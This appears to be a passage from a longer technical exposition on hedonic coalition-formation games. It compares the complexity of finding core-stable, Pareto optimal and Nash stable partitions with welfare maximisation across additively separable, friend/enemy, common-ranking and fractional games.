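An additively separable game may have no core-stable partition. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives an example with five agents at a round table. Each values its right neighbour at 1, its left neighbour at 2 and the other two at −4. Any coalition of two or more, other than a pair of neighbours, has a member who would rather be alone. A stable partition could therefore contain only pairs of neighbours and single agents, and since five is odd, at least one agent would be alone. If two neighbours are both alone, they block by pairing up. Otherwise exactly one agent is alone, and its right neighbour is paired with someone it values at 1. That neighbour values the lone agent at 2, and the lone agent would rather have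 a neighbour than be alone, so the two block.

Maximising welfare in this game is trivial. Each pair of neighbours is worth 3, and any two separate pairs give the optimum of 6.

Woeginger proved that deciding whether an additively separable game has a core-stable partition is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some object passes every one of a possibly huge number of quick tests. Here the object is a partition, and each test checks that a particular coalition does not block it. A computer that could instantly solve any problem in NP could maximise welfare by repeatedly checking whether some partition reaches a given total. It probably still could not quickly decide whether a core-stable partition exists, because most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. The problem stays Σ₂ᵖ-complete for symmetric games in which each agent has a non-zero value for only a bounded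 number of others, according to *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015).

Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, prove that even checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete on networks where every link touches one of two agents, x and y. They reduce from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, agents x and y value each other at 6.1. Agent x has a partner it values at 9, and y has one it values at 3. Each number a on the list becomes an agent that x values at a + 0.1 and y values at −a.

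Suppose x and y are with their partners and the number agents are alone. To block this partition, x and y must leave together and take some number agents with them. Agent x needs numbers that add up to about 3 or more, and y can tolerate no more than about 3, so the numbers must add up to exactly 3, half of the list's total. Taking the agent for 3 works, because x then gets 6.1 + 3.1 = 9.2, y gets 6.1 − 3 = 3.1, and the number agent gets 0.1. With a long list of large numbers, finding such a group is NP-hard. Yet these networks have treewidth at most 2, so dynamic programming finds the partition with the highest welfare in linear time.

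On trees with symmetric values, a partition with the highest total welfare is also in the core. It puts all agents with their friends and away from their enemies, so no agent could do better in any other coalition and no group can block it.

A planner may only need to worry about small groups, since large ones find it hard to coordinate. With 30 agents, there are 31,930 groups of at most four, and a computer can quickly check whether any of them blocks a partition. If the optimal partition has no coalition of more than four, a partition that passes this check also has at least half the optimal welfare, because the proof uses only subsets of optimal coalitions. But finding a partition that passes may be difficult. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis show that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for every fixed limit of three or more on blocking group size.

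### Friends and enemies

In friend-appreciating games, a core-stable partition always exists and is easy to compute, although maximising welfare is NP-hard. Dimitrov and Sung's mechanism finds one by grouping agents linked by chains of friendship in both directions. Suppose a group S blocks this partition. At least one of the coalitions that S draws members from, say C, has no friendships leading to the others.

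- If S leaves out part of C, some member of C in S has a friend among those left out. It has no friends elsewhere in S, so it ends up with fewer friends.
- If S includes all of C, the members of C have the same friends as before and at least as many enemies.

Either way, at least one member of S does not gain. Checking an arbitrary partition is much harder than computing this one. Woeginger's survey left open whether the check can be done in polynomial time, and *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (2022) proves that it is coNP-hard.

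If all friendships are mutual, this partition consists of the connected groups of friends. By the argument for symmetric games, it has at least half the optimal welfare, compared with the quarter guaranteed by the random split. If some friendships are one-sided, requiring core stability can reduce welfare to zero. In the earlier star of ten agents, the centre leaves any coalition it is in, so welfare is 0 instead of 2.5.

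Enemy-averse games, too, always have a core-stable partition. The greedy method that repeatedly takes a largest clique produces one, because the members of each clique cannot do better with anyone who is left. If a partition has no coalition as large as the largest clique, all the members of that clique would gain by forming it. Every core-stable partition therefore contains a largest clique, so finding a core-stable partition is NP-hard.

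Sung and Dimitrov also proved that checking whether a partition is in the core is coNP-complete in these games. To find out whether a network contains a triangle, we can give each node one new friend and make each pair a coalition. Everyone then has one friend and no enemies in their coalition, so only a group of three or more mutual friends would block, and such a group exists exactly when the network contains a triangle. To look for cliques of k nodes instead, we give each node k − 2 new friends who are also friends with each other.

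Even when enmity is one-sided, the core-stable partition's welfare is within a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, of the optimum. This is because it has at least half the welfare of the best partition into mutual friends, which is itself within a factor of (1 + √2)/2 of the optimum.

### When all members rank a coalition alike

*On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, 2022) studies games in which every member of a coalition S gets the same utility U(S), as when partners in a firm share its profit equally or students in a project group all receive the same grade. The input is a list of the possible coalitions with their nonnegative utilities.

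A core-stable partition is easy to find. We form the coalition with the highest utility on the list, delete all coalitions that overlap with it, and repeat. The members of the first coalition cannot do better in any other coalition, so they never join a blocking coalition. The same then holds for each later coalition in turn.

Maximising welfare is much harder. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's proof starts from the problem of finding a largest *independent set*, a set of nodes in a network with no links between them. This is as hard to approximate as the largest clique, because swapping linked and unlinked pairs turns one problem into the other.

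1. Each link of the network becomes an agent.
2. Each node v becomes a possible coalition, consisting of the links that end at v. If there are d of them, each gets a utility of 1/d, so the coalition has a total welfare of 1.
3. An agent on its own gets a tiny positive utility, and all other coalitions are worth nothing.

Two linked nodes cannot both have their coalition, because the link between them would have to be in both. The coalitions that form therefore correspond to an independent set, and welfare is the size of that set plus a negligible amount. For example, a ring of four nodes has four agents, one for each link, and two opposite nodes can each have their coalition, which gives a welfare of 2.

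Caskurlu and Kizilkaya state the result as a barrier of n^(1−ε), but this bound is in terms of the number of nodes in the network. The agents are the links, and a network of m nodes can have about m²/2 of them. In terms of the number of agents, the reduction therefore rules out only ratios of n^(1/2−ε).

A different greedy rule, which always forms the available coalition with the highest U(S)·√|S|, almost reaches this limit with a √n-approximation. To see why, let x be this value for a chosen coalition S. Choosing S rules out at most |S| coalitions of the optimal partition that were still available, and each such coalition O has a welfare of at most x·√|O|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their total welfare is at most x·√(|S|·n), which is √n times the welfare of S.

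The core-stable rule ranks coalitions by U(S) alone, so a small coalition with a slightly higher utility can prevent a large one. Suppose a firm of 100 partners would give each of them 1, but one partner could earn 1.01 alone and the others would earn nothing without the whole firm. In every core-stable partition that partner works alone, and welfare is 1.01 instead of 100. A core-stable partition always has at least 1/n of the optimal welfare. In the optimal partition, some agent and all the other members of its coalition each get at least 1/n of the optimal welfare. If another partition's total welfare were below that amount, they would all gain by forming their coalition.

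### The classes side by side

In fractional games, the core may be empty even when all values are 0 or 1, and deciding whether it is empty is NP-hard. The table compares these results with those for the other classes. The ratios are for polynomial-time algorithms, and the lower limits assume P ≠ NP.

| Class | Core-stable partition | Highest welfare |
|---|---|---|
| additively separable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether one exists | NP-hard; ratio n, but not n^(1−ε) |
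| friend-appreciating | polynomial time | NP-hard; ratio 4, or 2 if friendships are mutual |
| enemy-averse | always exists, NP-hard to find | NP-hard; ratio about n, but not n^(1−ε) |
| same utility for all members | polynomial time | NP-hard; ratio √n, but not n^(1/2−ε) |
| fractional | NP-hard to decide whether one exists | NP-hard; ratio 2 |
| modified fractional, symmetric with values 0 and 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |

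In symmetric games, a core-stable partition always has at least half the maximum welfare, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a 2-approximation of the maximum welfare. This explains why core-stable partitions are hard to find in enemy-averse games. The argument does not apply to games where all members of a coalition get the same utility, because core stability guarantees only 1/n of the maximum welfare in those games.

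### Pareto optimality

Every partition with the highest welfare is Pareto optimal, because a partition that made some agent better off and none worse off would have higher total welfare. The converse is false. In the running example, {a,b},{c,d},{e} is Pareto optimal but does not have the highest welfare. It is Pareto optimal because c and d can both keep at least 6 only as a pair, and a and b can then keep 3 only if they stay together.

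Aziz and colleagues give a quick way to find some Pareto optimal partition when no value is 0. Their algorithm picks any agent as leader, groups it with all the remaining agents it likes, and repeats with those who are left. The first leader has its favourite coalition and would lose from any change to it, so a Pareto improvement would have to leave that coalition unchanged. The same argument applies to each later leader in turn.

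The choice of leader can greatly affect welfare. In the running example, starting with a, b or e yields the optimum of 20. Starting with d yields {c,d,e},{a,b}, with a welfare of 16, and leaves e at −1 because d likes e but c does not. In other games, the method produces negative welfare. Suppose agent 1 and each of two others value each other at 1, while the other two value each other at −3. With agent 1 as leader, all three end up together. Agent 1 gets 2 and the others get −2 each, for a total of −2. This partition is still Pareto optimal, because any change would make agent 1 worse off.

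Bullinger shows that a Pareto optimal partition is also easy to find in symmetric additively separable games with values of 0. But if the partition must also leave nobody worse off than they would be alone, finding one becomes NP-hard, both in these games and in symmetric fractional ones. Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, even for symmetric games without zeros, where finding such a partition is easy.

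In *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini (2016) divide the optimal welfare by the welfare of the worst Pareto optimal partition. They describe this ratio as a measure of the most welfare a society can lose by refusing every change that harms a member. The ratio can be infinite in additively separable games, as the three-agent example shows, but it is 1 if no value is negative or if the game is symmetric and its network has no cycles.

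In fractional games, the ratio has no upper bound even when all values are non-negative. If four agents in a row have values of 1, 200 and 1 between neighbours, pairing the middle two gives a welfare of 200. Pairing the first two and the last two gives 2, yet this partition is Pareto optimal because the agents at the ends cannot get 1/2 in any other coalition.

When friendships are mutual and all values are 0 or 1, the ratio is at most 2Δ(Δ + 1), where Δ is the largest number of friends any agent has. An agent in a coalition of more than Δ(Δ + 1) members gets less than 1/(Δ + 1). Splitting such a coalition into stars would give every member at least 1/(Δ + 1), so a Pareto optimal partition has no coalition this large. Every agent who is not alone in a Pareto optimal partition therefore gets at least 1/(Δ(Δ + 1)), and the optimal welfare is at most twice the number of these agents.

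On trees, the upper limit drops to Δ + 2, and some trees come close. Suppose a manager has ten team leaders as friends, and each team leader has nine other friends. Keeping all 101 people together is Pareto optimal, because the manager would get less in any smaller coalition that includes all the friends of its team leaders. The total welfare is 200/101, or about 1.98, whereas separate teams give about 18.

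In modified fractional hedonic games with mutual friendships and values of 0 and 1, Elkind and colleagues proved that every Pareto optimal partition has at least half the highest possible welfare. Bullinger later showed that every such partition has the highest possible welfare.

Pareto optimality and core stability do not imply each other. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 whether it is alone or with agent 2, while agent 2 gets 1 with agent 1 and 0 alone. Keeping them apart is core stable because agent 1 would not gain from joining agent 2, but it is not Pareto optimal. In games where all members of a coalition get the same utility, some partition always has both properties. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya obtain one by maximizing the highest utility, then the second highest, and so on. Finding such a partition is NP-hard even if coalitions have at most three members.

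### The prices of Nash stability in fractional games

For Nash stability, the price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ widely. Suppose 100 agents stand in a row, and each values its neighbours at 1 and everyone else at 0. With fractional utilities, the grand coalition is Nash stable because an agent who left would be alone and get 0, but its welfare is just 1.98. The best partition consists of 50 pairs and has a welfare of 50. It is also Nash stable, since an agent who joined a neighbouring pair would get 1/3 instead of 1/2. The price of stability in this game is therefore 1, while the price of anarchy is at least 25.

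The partition with the highest welfare is not always stable. In *On the Price of Stability of Fractional Hedonic Games*, Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2015) describe a game with a group of h + 2 mutual friends, h of whom each have one further friend outside the group. For h = 10, there are 22 agents, and the only Nash stable partition is the grand coalition. It contains 76 friendships and has a welfare of 2 × 76/22, or about 6.9, while splitting the agents into 11 pairs of friends gives a welfare of 11.

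1. Each outside friend must be with its only friend, since it gets 0 anywhere else.
2. The two group members without outside friends must be together. If they are apart, one of them has m friends in a coalition of 2m + 1 agents and gets less than 1/2. By joining the other, it would get exactly 1/2.
3. Any other group member who is not with these two gets exactly 1/2, because half of its coalition are its friends. In their coalition, it would have more friends than non-friends, counting itself as a non-friend, and would get more than 1/2.

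As h grows, the ratio approaches 2. Kaklamanis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *On the price of stability of some simple graph-based hedonic games*, raise this lower bound to 1 + √6/2, or about 2.22, by combining cliques of different sizes. No constant upper bound is known for all networks, and Bilò and colleagues describe finding one as their main open problem. For mutual friendships with values of 0 and 1, the shape of the network makes a large difference:

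| Network of friends | Price of Nash stability |
|---|---|
| any | at least 2.22 |
| no triangles | at most 18/7, or about 2.57 |
| two sides, with friendships only between them | between 1.0025 and 1.0294 |
| no cycles of three or four agents | 1 |

Under the modified rule, Kaklamanis and colleagues prove that the price of stability is 1 for every network of this kind.

A partition has at least a quarter of the optimal welfare if no pair of friends blocks it, meaning that no two friends would both gain by leaving to form their own coalition. In such a partition, two agents with utility below 1/2 cannot be friends, because each would get 1/2 as a pair. Every friendship therefore includes at least one agent with utility 1/2 or more. If there are H such agents, the partition's welfare is at least H/2. In an optimal partition, a coalition with p of these agents and q others contains at most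 pq + p²/2 friendships, so its welfare is at most 2p. Summing over all coalitions shows that the optimal welfare is at most 2H.

In *Local Core Stability in Simple Symmetric Fractional Hedonic Games*, Carosi, Monaco and Moscardelli (2019) study a weaker form of the core in which only groups of mutual friends can leave together. They show that some partition is always stable against such groups, even when the core is empty. Since a pair of friends is the smallest such group, this partition has more than a quarter of the optimal welfare whenever there are any friendships.
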